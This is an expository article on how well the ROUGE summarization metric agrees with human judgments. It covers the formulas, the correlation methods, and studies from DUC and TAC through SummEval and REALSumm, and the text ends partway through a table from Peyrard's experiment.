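# Does ROUGE track human preferences for summaries, and why the agreement can fall as models improve

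## How ROUGE scores a summary and how its agreement with people is measured

An automatic summarization program writes a short text that conveys the main content of a longer one. The most direct way to find out whether a new program writes better summaries than an old one is to have people read and judge them. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is the most common substitute for human judgments. It is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a machine summary shares with one or more reference summaries, usually written by people.

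Researchers use automatic scores as a substitute for human judgements because human judgements take a lot of work to collect. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, needed thousands of hours of paid work to collect the human comparisons on which they trained their models. A widely used test set contains 11,490 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but two collections of human judgements drawn from it cover only 100 articles each (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*). A computer can score summaries of all 11,490 as often as a researcher likes. Research groups therefore rely on automatic scores during development, to decide which ideas to keep, and in publications, to rank their systems against those of other groups.

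*NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of how researchers test text-generating programs, reports that by 2010 the field expected summarization papers to use ROUGE and that human evaluation had become unusual at its main conferences. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent summarization papers at three conferences and still found ROUGE in 79% of them, compared with 44% for the next most common score of the same type. Whether this reliance is sound depends on how often ROUGE agrees with human readers. Researchers measure that agreement in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same summaries.

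### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-N is the general name. Let $c_{ref}(g)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the reference summary, and $c_{sum}(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the machine summary. The overlap is

$$O_n = \sum_g \min\big(c_{ref}(g),\, c_{sum}(g)\big)$$

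The minimum means that a summary gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the reference does. Three scores follow from the overlap:

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{\sum_g c_{ref}(g)} \qquad P_n = \frac{O_n}{\sum_g c_{sum}(g)} \qquad F1_n = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

Recall, $R_n$, is the share of the reference that appears in the summary, and precision, $P_n$, is the share of the summary that appears in the reference. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

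Lin (2004) presented the original software package in *ROUGE* and emphasized recall, as the name suggests. Recall alone favors longer summaries, which have more chances to include the reference's words, and *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) gives this as the reason for adding precision. If the reference reads "the council rejected the new budget" and the summary reads "the council rejected the new budget on Tuesday after a long debate", all six reference words appear, so recall is 1. Only six of the summary's twelve words match, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

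ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and a summary of $k$ words,

$$R_L = \frac{LCS}{m} \qquad P_L = \frac{LCS}{k}$$

and F1 combines them as before. Lin illustrated the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share three words with the reference, and both share one word pair, "the gunman". ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 therefore cannot separate them, although the second candidate reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 3/4 and the second 2/4.

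A metric can be sensitive to word order without being sensitive to meaning. Two six-word candidates for the earlier council example show this, with "the council rejected the new budget" as the reference. All three texts are the same length, so each candidate's recall, precision and F1 are equal.

| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the council approved the new budget" | No | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
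| B: "councillors voted down the spending plan" | Yes | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

Candidate A matches five of the six reference words ("the" twice, "council", "new" and "budget") and three of the five word pairs ("the council", "the new" and "new budget"), but it gets the most important word wrong. Candidate B matches only the word "the" and none of the pairs.

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives a similar but longer pair of summaries, about the Apollo 11 mission. One has the astronauts landing on Mars but keeps most of the reference's phrasing. It scores higher than the other, which is correct but has "moon rocks" where the reference has "lunar samples". The guide advises scoring against several well-written references, and ROUGE then takes either the maximum or the mean of the scores. In the council example, a second reference reading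 "councillors voted against the spending plan" would raise candidate B, the true summary, to 0.83 on ROUGE-1 under the maximum. That would only tie it with candidate A, the false one, which would keep its 0.83 from the first reference. Under the mean, both would score 0.50.

Published scores also depend on how the software prepares the text. Some versions reduce words to their stems, so that "killed" matches "kill", and some drop common words such as "the". *CiteBench* (2022) traced a gap of about 3 points, on the usual scale of 0 to 100, to two ROUGE packages, only one of which stems words by default. Differences between scores in separate papers may therefore come from the packages used.

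### What human judges look for

ROUGE produces one number per summary, but the human judgement on the other side of the comparison takes several forms. In the simplest, people rate each summary on a scale. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers, the people they paid to judge summaries, give scores from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- **Coverage**: how much of the important information in the source the summary contains. A summary that lacks at least one piece a reader needs to understand the situation gets a 4.
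- **Accuracy**: whether the summary's statements match the source. Any unsupported statement, however small, limits the score to 5, and a summary that exactly contradicts the source gets a 1.
- **Coherence**: how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- **Overall quality**: how well the summary represents the source, taking in the other three and anything else the labeler considers important.

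Candidate A above would earn top marks for coherence and the lowest mark for accuracy. Other studies collect ratings of relevance, which *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes as selecting only the most salient facts from the source. A metric can track one of these qualities and miss another, so a correlation with human judgement is hard to interpret without knowing which quality people rated.

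A second approach has judges check how much of a model summary's content appears in the machine summary. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization evaluations that began in 2001 under a US defence research programme, used this method. A person read the source documents and wrote a model summary of about 100 words, which software split into units of roughly a clause. For each unit, a judge marked the parts of the machine summary that expressed any of the same facts and estimated how much of the unit's meaning they conveyed, as 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The average over all units was the summary's coverage score. Lin's first validation of ROUGE compared ROUGE scores with these coverage scores.

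The procedure had serious faults. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau cited a finding that judges agreed with their own earlier decisions only 82% of the time. They noted that human-written summaries could score as low as 0.1 while machine summaries reached 0.5. They blamed much of the trouble on the use of a single model summary, since competent writers choose different facts.

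The Pyramid method starts from several human summaries of the same documents. Annotators identify content units, which are facts that one or more of the summaries express, regardless of wording, and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, all four writers reported that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that unit has weight 4. Three writers dated the indictment to 1991, so that unit has weight 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

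Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best possible summary with four units totals 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one claim found in no reference totals 10, so it scores 10/14, or about 0.71. A summary loses no points for paraphrasing, because a person matches its claims to the units.

Nenkova and Passonneau found that they needed at least five human summaries for stable scores. With only one, the score of the same summary could change by as much as 0.5 depending on whose summary it was compared with. ROUGE has the same problem whenever a dataset supplies a single reference, and its scores also depend on the reference writer's exact words.

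In the third form of judgement, people choose between two summaries of the same text. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write down what they understood from each summary before reading the source, to expose ambiguities that the source would otherwise clear up. The labelers then read the source and marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Their instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier qualities but no fixed rule for trading one against another.

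Choices between two summaries can be close. In one comparison, a woman had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of her situation but included a doubt she had not expressed, while the other was entirely accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Each choice combines coverage, accuracy and everything else into one judgment, so it shows which summary a person prefers but not why.

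### The datasets and the two kinds of model

Most of the evidence on ROUGE comes from three bodies of text.

The DUC evaluations had 15 participating systems in 2001 and 25 in 2004, and covered summaries of single documents and of groups of related documents. The Text Analysis Conference (TAC) continued them. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) used data from the 2008 TAC round, in which judges rated the overall responsiveness of 58 systems on 48 sets of documents.

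**CNN/DailyMail** pairs news articles with the "highlights" that the two news sites published beside them, which serve as reference summaries. The human judgements come from SummEval, which has relevance ratings for 16 systems, and REALSumm, which has scores for 25 systems from a lighter version of the Pyramid method.

In the Reddit TL;DR dataset, the sources are Reddit posts and the references are short summaries that the posters wrote themselves ("TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues filtered the dataset to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships.

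How a model is trained to summarize also matters to the comparison. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate reference summaries by raising the probability it assigns to them, word by word, given the source. Stiennon and colleagues objected that this procedure does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from harmless ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also teaches the model to imitate bad references.

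A human-feedback model begins as a supervised model and then goes through further training. Labelers compare pairs of summaries, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It assigns each summary $y$ of a source $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and training fits these numbers so that the probability of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, then adjusts the summarizer to earn a high value of

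$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{RL}$ and $\pi_{SFT}$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original supervised model assign to the summary. The second term penalizes the model in training for diverging from the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the summarizer could start producing kinds of text for which the reward model's training data contained no human judgements.

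Labelers preferred the summaries of a human-feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters over the Reddit references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Supervised training moves a model towards the wording of the references, and ROUGE measures overlap with that wording. Human feedback moves it towards summaries the labelers liked, whether or not they use the reference's words.

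### From scores to a measure of agreement

The testing of a metric against human judgements goes by the name of meta-evaluation. It usually ends in a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (the metric and the people order things in opposite ways) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (full agreement). Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Kendall's tau works with pairs. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that the metric and the people rank the same way, and $Q$ the number they rank in opposite ways. If neither side has ties,

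$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

Deutsch and colleagues used a version that accounts for ties by enlarging the denominator to $\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}$, where $T$ is the number of pairs tied only in the metric's scores and $U$ is the number tied only in the human scores.

Any of the three coefficients can apply at two levels. Suppose $N$ systems each summarize the same $M$ documents, and let $m_{ij}$ and $h_{ij}$ be the metric score and the human score of system $i$ on document $j$. The system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all documents before it compares them:

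$$r_{SYS} = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\left\{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j m_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_j h_{ij}\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

The summary-level correlation compares the systems' summaries of one document at a time, and averages the resulting correlations:

$$r_{SUM} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathrm{Corr}\left(\left\{\left(m_{ij},\ h_{ij}\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

These terms vary between papers. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls this second quantity "sample-level" and reserves "summary-level" for a correlation over all summaries, pooled across documents. Pooling mixes in differences between documents. If some articles are easy to summarize, both ROUGE and the human scores may be higher for their summaries, which would raise the correlation even if ROUGE cannot pick the better of two summaries of the same article.

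The two levels can differ sharply. In this invented example, three systems summarize three documents. Each cell gives the ROUGE score out of 100, then the human rating out of 7.

| System | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 / 5 | 30 / 6 | 41 / 7 | 37 / 6 |
| Y | 35 / 6 | 36 / 3 | 22 / 6 | 31 / 5 |
| Z | 25 / 3 | 22 / 4 | 25 / 2 | 24 / 3 |

By mean score, ROUGE and the raters both rank X first, Y second and Z third. They agree on all three pairs of systems, so the system-level tau is 1. Agreement is much weaker within documents. ROUGE and the raters agree on two of the three pairs for documents 1 and 3, but only one for document 2. Tau is therefore 0.33 for documents 1 and 3 and −0.33 for document 2, and the average, 0.11, is the summary-level correlation. Errors on single summaries fall in both directions and largely cancel in the means, while the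 difference in quality between the systems remains. A researcher could therefore trust ROUGE here to rank the three systems, but not to choose the best summary of a particular document.

For choices between two summaries, the natural measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs in which the metric and the person pick the same summary. Coin flips would reach 50%. In the invented table, ROUGE and the raters agree on five of the nine pairs within documents, or 56%. When there are no ties, an agreement rate $a$ converts directly into Kendall's tau:

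$$\tau = a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$$

Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from their supervised models, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from their human-feedback model. At 57% agreement, 100 pairs contain 57 matches and 43 mismatches, which gives a tau of 0.14. At 50%, tau is 0.

Labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time across the comparisons that trained the reward models, which is a tau of 0.44. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. ROUGE's 57% is therefore well below the rate at which people agree with each other, though closer to that rate than to 100%.

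## Correlation studies across many summarization systems

Researchers trust ROUGE mainly because of system-level correlations, which show whether ROUGE and human judges rank systems alike. The main studies of these correlations appeared between 2003 and 2021 and cover only systems that predate today's language models. Their results explain how ROUGE became the standard, but researchers need to test ROUGE separately on summaries by current models.

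### Early tests on DUC and TAC data

In *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003), Lin and Hovy looked for an automatic replacement for the human coverage scores of DUC 2001. They started from BLEU, a machine translation metric based on n-gram precision. They ranked 14 sources of single-document summaries (11 systems, two human writers and a simple baseline). The Spearman correlation between BLEU's ranking and the human ranking was 0.66 with one reference summary and 0.82 with three.

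Because coverage scores are a form of recall, Lin and Hovy switched to n-gram recall, the measure that became ROUGE-N. They tested it on the single-document task and on multi-document summaries of four lengths from 12 systems. Single words gave correlations of 0.88 to 0.99, word pairs 0.75 to 0.96, and four-word sequences only 0.34 to 0.75. These figures exclude stopwords (common words such as "the"). Including them lowered the single-word correlation for 100-word multi-document summaries from 0.90 to 0.64.

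The conditions suited ROUGE. Most of the systems were extractive, meaning they copied whole sentences from the source. Lin and Hovy suggested that matching single words worked well because copied sentences have few grammatical faults for longer n-grams to detect. The human scores also came from comparing each summary with a reference summary, as ROUGE does. A correlation of 0.99 therefore meant that counting words could replace a person who checks a summary against a reference, but not that readers would prefer the summaries with the highest scores.

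In 2004, Lin tested ROUGE on more DUC tasks. He found that using several reference summaries gave higher correlations with human judgments than using one, but that one was enough for ROUGE to be effective.

Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*, worked on a larger scale, using TAC data from 2008 to 2011 with 43 to 58 systems a year, 44 to 48 topics and four references for each topic. Their two human measures were the Pyramid score and responsiveness. To rate responsiveness, a judge reads a statement of what the user wants to know and rates how well the summary meets that need, without seeing any reference.

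For each pair of systems, Owczarzak and colleagues checked whether ROUGE and each human measure gave the same system the higher score. ROUGE-2 agreed with the Pyramid scores on 89% of pairs and with responsiveness on 83%. If there were no ties, these rates correspond to a Kendall's tau of 0.78 and 0.66. The researchers had expected lower agreement with responsiveness because Pyramid annotators work from human summaries, as ROUGE does, while responsiveness also reflects how clearly a summary presents its information.

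They also tested which differences were statistically significant, meaning too consistent across topics to be explained by chance. ROUGE-2 and the Pyramid scores agreed on whether the difference was significant for 81% of pairs. The two metrics showed significant differences in opposite directions for only 0.19% of pairs.

They recommended ROUGE-2 recall for comparing machine systems with each other and ROUGE-1 recall for comparing machines with human writers. In the comparisons with human writers, ROUGE-1 recall agreed with the Pyramid scores on 99% of pairs, compared with 94% for ROUGE-2. In both cases they advised reducing words to their stems but keeping stopwords, whereas Lin and Hovy had obtained better results without stopwords.

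In *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, Graham (2015) objected that Owczarzak and colleagues had compared only six versions of ROUGE. The software offers eight ways of counting matches, and users can choose whether to stem words, whether to drop stopwords, which of precision, recall or F1 to report, and whether to take the mean or the median over summaries. These choices make 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 versions.

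Graham tested all of them on DUC 2004 data against a different human measure, which averaged each coverage score with judges' ratings of seven aspects of linguistic quality. Graham added these ratings because coverage scores favour recall by design and ignore the order of a summary's contents, so a summary with its parts reversed would keep its score.

Across 192 versions of ROUGE, Pearson correlations with this combined measure ranged from 0.293 to 0.786. The best version was ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and without stopwords. The ROUGE-2 version that Owczarzak and colleagues had recommended reached 0.707, and BLEU, which had been used mainly for translation, reached 0.797. Many of the differences were too small to show which version was better, and the version that does best on one dataset will usually do somewhat worse on others. But the full range is too wide to dismiss for these reasons,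 so a reported correlation means little unless the reader knows which version of ROUGE was used.

### Neural systems on news articles

By the late 2010s most new summarizers were neural networks, and many were abstractive, meaning they wrote new sentences instead of copying sentences from the article. Researchers still evaluated them with ROUGE, usually on CNN/DailyMail, which has one reference summary per article, compared with four in TAC.

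In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings for summaries of 100 articles by 13 systems, ten abstractive and three extractive. Five judges rated each summary for relevance, consistency with the source, fluency and coherence. Pearson correlations were close to zero; for relevance, they were 0.07 with ROUGE-1 and 0.03 with ROUGE-2. Rank correlations were higher, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.3 for all systems together and 0.42 to 0.49 for the extractive ones. Adding up to nine more references did not improve the correlations, and mostly lowered them for the extractive systems.

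These results probably measure something different from the TAC figures, so the apparent collapse in correlation may not be real. A single ranking of three systems without ties can only produce a tau of −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. The values of 0.42 to 0.49 for three extractive systems are therefore presumably averages over articles, which makes them closer to summary-level correlations than to system-level ones.

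The choice of judges may also have contributed to the low correlations. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers and experts rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles on the same four qualities, and the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. The three experts did not agree well with each other at first either. Their agreement coefficient (1 is perfect) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round, when they could see each other's scores and revise their own. In their earlier study, Kryściński and colleagues had deliberately sought the judgement of an average English speaker. If those ratings were as noisy as the crowd ratings in SummEval, no metric could have matched them closely.

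Fabbri and colleagues used the expert ratings to compute system-level correlations, with 11 references per article. The values below are Kendall's tau. The last column is for the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source, a measure that uses no reference.

| Quality | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Length of copied passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
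| Consistency | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

A tau of 0.41 means that ROUGE-1 and the experts ordered about 71% of system pairs the same way for relevance. For ROUGE-L, the share is about 62%. Both are well below the 83% to 89% for ROUGE-2 on TAC data.

The higher correlations for consistency need careful interpretation because ROUGE does not use the source text and so cannot directly detect invented facts. Fabbri and colleagues suggested that the correlation arose because most of the systems copied heavily from the source. The last column of the table supports this explanation, since the length of copied passages tracked consistency better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 did. Systems that copied long passages made few factual errors, and in this group they also tended to score well on ROUGE. The correlation might not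 hold for systems that paraphrase accurately.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) report the results most favourable to ROUGE from this period in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*. Their collection of human judgements, REALSumm, covers 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive, on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They split each reference into short statements of fact, about ten on average, and four crowd workers marked which statements a reader could infer from each machine summary. ROUGE-2 correlated significantly better with these judgements at the system level than the other seven metrics they compared, both for the abstractive systems and for all 25 together. On the older TAC data, two of the other metrics had correlated better than ROUGE-2.

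This human measure is close to ROUGE in design, because both give credit only for what the reference contains. In one REALSumm example, a reference about a football match yielded 13 statements, and a summary by BART, a neural model, received credit for seven of them. The summary also named the stadium, but received no credit for that because the reference did not name it. REALSumm shows that ROUGE-2 was a good proxy for how many of the reference's facts a summary recovered. The relevance ratings in SummEval instead come from experts who had the source article and judged what was important in it.

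### Why averaging over documents raises the correlation

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, measured both levels on the same summaries. They ran ten systems on 150 CNN/DailyMail articles and had annotators mark every error, such as an omitted key point, an irrelevant addition or a false statement. Each error carried a penalty of 1, 5 or 10 points, depending on its severity. The researchers divided the total penalty by the number of words and converted the result to a score out of 100. The Pearson correlations with ROUGE were as follows.

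| Level of comparison | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten system averages | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 1,500 single summaries | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A simple model shows how the same scores can give such different correlations. Suppose system $i$ has an underlying quality $q_i$. The human score of one of its summaries is $q_i$ plus a random deviation, and the ROUGE score is $q_i$ plus another, independent deviation. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance of quality between systems, and $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$ the variances of the human and ROUGE deviations. Averaging over $M$ documents divides the variance of each deviation by $M$ but leaves the differences in quality untouched, so the correlation between the averages is

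$$\rho_M = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\left(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_h^2/M\right)\left(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_m^2/M\right)}}$$

If $\sigma_q^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_h^2 = \sigma_m^2 = 9$, the correlation is 0.10 for single summaries, 0.53 with 10 documents, and 0.92 with 100. ROUGE is no better at judging any one summary with 100 documents than with one.

The deviations for single summaries are large partly because a reference reflects one writer's choices. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to summarize news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles had 16.6 sentences on average, and at least three of the five people agreed on only 0.63 sentences per article. The ROUGE score of a single summary therefore depends partly on who happened to write the reference, but over 100 articles this affects all systems to a similar degree.

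Averaging ROUGE over more articles does not remove an error that favours the same system on every article. In Huang and colleagues' data, Bottom-Up, which selects words from the source and then builds a summary around them, ranked fifth of ten systems on ROUGE-1 but ninth on the human measure. Its summaries reproduced much of the references' wording but contained many factual errors.

A system-level correlation also depends on which systems are included. The weakest of the ten, an early neural model, had the lowest ROUGE-1 score and a human score of 36.6, while the other nine had human scores between 68 and 89. Without it, the published averages give a correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.78.

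Averaging scores across a system's summaries does not always improve a metric's correlation with human judgments. For the extractive systems in REALSumm, most metrics had higher correlations at summary level than at system level. MoverScore, which compares texts using numerical representations of their words' meanings, had a correlation of 0.74 for single summaries and 0.05 for systems. A likely reason is that these systems were close in average quality, which left little real difference for a metric to detect.

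### How uncertain the correlations are

A correlation across 10 or 16 systems comes from very few data points, and another set of systems might have given a different figure. Deutsch and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate how much the figure might vary. They started with a table of scores that had one row per system and one column per document, then drew rows and columns at random, allowing repeats, until they had a new table of the same size. They computed the correlation for that table, repeated the process many times, and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

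They sampled both systems and documents because researchers use metrics on new systems and new texts. To check the method, they split QAEval scores, which come from another metric, in half 1,000 times and tested whether an interval computed on one half contained the correlation on the other. At system level, intervals that allowed only for new documents contained it 58% to 70% of the time, far short of the intended 95%. Intervals that allowed for both new systems and new documents contained it 82% to 98% of the time. The choice of systems contributed more uncertainty than the choice of documents, so rating the same few systems' summaries of more articles would not make the correlations much more certain.

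For ROUGE-2, the interval for the system-level tau was 0.49 to 0.74 on the 58 systems of TAC 2008 and −0.09 to 0.84 on the 16 systems of SummEval. Deutsch and colleagues calculated from the SummEval interval that ROUGE-2 might order anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly, and 54% would be worse than guessing. They thought the true rate was unlikely to be at either extreme. Even so, the SummEval data are not enough to distinguish a good metric from a nearly useless one.

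Intervals on REALSumm were narrower and generally higher. Deutsch and colleagues attribute this to how the two groups chose what to annotate. Fabbri and colleagues picked articles at random, while Bhandari and colleagues sampled across the range of automatic scores. This gave REALSumm a mix of good and bad summaries that is easier for a metric to rank but less typical of the data as a whole. REALSumm also had more systems and a human measure closer to ROUGE, so the sampling may not be the only cause.

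### The case for ROUGE

ROUGE's defenders can argue that it gives developers a quick and repeatable way to compare systems, even if it can't judge a single summary. Lin and Hovy reported that NIST, the US standards institute that ran DUC, spent about 3,000 hours of staff time on each of the 2001 and 2002 rounds, choosing documents, writing summaries and judging the results. Once the reference summaries exist, ROUGE can score a new system against them in minutes, and the same software with the same settings will give the same score every time. Human ratings are less repeatable, as the disagreement between crowd workers and experts in SummEval shows.

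The evidence for ROUGE is strongest when systems' scores differ widely. In the four years of TAC data, whenever two systems' ROUGE-2 scores differed by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system with the higher ROUGE-2 score also scored higher on the human measures. A developer who saw a gain of that size could reasonably conclude that the summaries' content had improved. Owczarzak and colleagues called their results very encouraging, which was a fair description for systems of that period.

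ROUGE also performed well against its early alternatives. Deutsch and colleagues compared it with nine other metrics. Only BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, and QAEval, which uses automatic question answering, significantly outperformed it in some settings. None of the others consistently beat every version of ROUGE. An imperfect metric that everyone reports can be more useful than a slightly different one that few people use, provided the systems being compared differ enough in quality.

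By 2019, competing systems often had similar ROUGE scores. The 13 systems that Kryściński and colleagues studied had ROUGE-2 scores between 0.173 and 0.190 on CNN/DailyMail, a range of only 0.017. On the TAC data, ROUGE-2 had ranked the wrong system higher about half the time when scores differed by less than 0.013. That threshold may not apply exactly to CNN/DailyMail, but most of the gaps between the 13 systems were smaller.

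## What happens when only similar summaries are compared

A correlation across 16 or 58 systems includes many easy comparisons between a good system and a poor one. Researchers who use ROUGE to test a new idea usually have to compare two competent systems, which is harder. Several studies have therefore recalculated agreement using only the best systems, the highest-scoring summaries or the closest pairs.

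ROUGE usually agrees less with human preferences when only similar summaries are compared. The reason is hard to establish because good systems also tend to be close in quality. ROUGE may be worse at judging good summaries than bad ones, or it may be poor at distinguishing summaries of similar quality, whether good or bad.

### The best systems

In *A Decade of Automatic Content Evaluation of News Summaries*, Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2013) used the TAC data from 2008 to 2011 but kept only the top 30 systems in each of eight tasks, roughly the better half. They checked agreement pair by pair, as Owczarzak and colleagues had done, with 435 pairs of systems per task.

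ROUGE-2 agreed with the Pyramid scores on 69% of pairs and with responsiveness on 63%. Across all systems, Owczarzak and colleagues had found 89% agreement with the Pyramid scores and more than 80% with responsiveness. None of the other seven versions of ROUGE agreed with the Pyramid scores on more than 69% of pairs or with responsiveness on more than 64%.

Rankel and colleagues attributed the drop to the removal of the weaker systems, but other differences between the two studies probably account for some of it. Fifty systems, a typical number for a TAC round, form 1,225 pairs. If ROUGE-2 agrees with the Pyramid scores on 89% of all pairs but on only 69% of the 435 pairs within the top 30 systems, it must agree on practically all of the other 790. Agreement that high is plausible for pairs of a strong and a weak system, but not for pairs of two weak ones.

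The human scores also often failed to separate the top systems. Over the eight tasks, only 27% of pairs differed significantly on the Pyramid score and 19% on responsiveness. In the two tasks of 2011, responsiveness separated 5 and 11 of the 435 pairs. When judges do not reliably favour either system, even a very good metric will match their ranking only a little more than half the time.

Of the pairs that differed significantly on ROUGE-1, only 37% also differed significantly on the Pyramid score and 24% on responsiveness, both of which are human scores. Rankel and colleagues improved the agreement by counting a difference only if it was significant on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-4 and a version of ROUGE based on grammatical relations. On the 2008 to 2010 data, 77% of the differences that met this rule were also significant on the Pyramid score, compared with 43% for ROUGE-1 alone. But the rule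 detected only 36% of the real differences, while ROUGE-1 detected 69%.

Later data do not all show the same decline. For REALSumm and the TAC data, Bhandari and colleagues ranked the systems by human score and recalculated the correlations for smaller and smaller groups of top systems. On TAC 2008 and the combined set of 25 REALSumm systems, the correlations fell and eventually turned negative. On TAC 2009, ROUGE-2 had a negative correlation for every group of fewer than 50 systems. No TAC round in these years had more than 58 systems, so removing fewer than ten of the weakest was enough to make the correlation negative.

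Among the abstractive systems in REALSumm, however, ROUGE-2's correlation with human judgments stayed high at every group size. Among the extractive systems, the correlation improved for all three ROUGE scores as the group shrank. The researchers did not test any of these changes for significance because the groups were so small.

When only four systems are compared, the correlation between metrics and human scores can take almost any value by chance. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined this problem in machine translation. The organisers of a 2019 comparison of translation metrics had ranked systems by human score and recalculated the correlation as they kept fewer and fewer of the best. In seven of 18 language pairs, it fell towards zero or below by the time only four systems remained.

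Mathur and colleagues therefore held the number of systems constant. They calculated the correlation for the worst four systems, moved up by one system, recalculated, and continued to the top. They did the same with groups of eight. If metrics were less reliable for good systems, the correlation should have declined as the systems improved.

They found no consistent trend. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. The researchers concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether a metric's reliability depends on the systems' quality. They suggested that low correlations in small groups may reflect how close the systems are in quality.

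### The highest-scoring summaries

When few systems are available, researchers can instead generate large numbers of summaries by computer. Peyrard (2019) did this in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* because newer systems scored higher than most of the summaries that TAC judges had rated. No human judgements existed for summaries in that higher range, so he measured whether automatic metrics agreed with one another there.

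He compared ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and three other metrics. ROUGE-WE gives credit for word pairs with similar meanings, JS-2 compares how often each word pair occurs in the summary and the references, and S3 is trained to predict Pyramid scores. The experiment had four steps.

1. For each topic in TAC 2008 and 2009, a genetic algorithm produced 400 summaries for each metric. Such an algorithm starts with random candidates, favours those with the highest scores, and combines and alters them to make new ones. The results ranged from random summaries to ones near the highest score the metric could give.
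2. Peyrard pooled the summaries for all five metrics and removed duplicates, which left about 1,763 per topic. This was the whole range.
3. He then kept every summary that scored higher than LexRank, a standard extractive system, on at least one metric. About 102 per topic remained, and these formed the top range.
4. For each topic he calculated Kendall's tau between every two metrics, then averaged over topics. He did the same for the summaries that TAC judges had rated, which he called the average range.

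The results for ROUGE-2 were as follows.

| ROUGE-2 compared with | Whole range | Average range | Top range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.708 | 0.532 | −0.187 |
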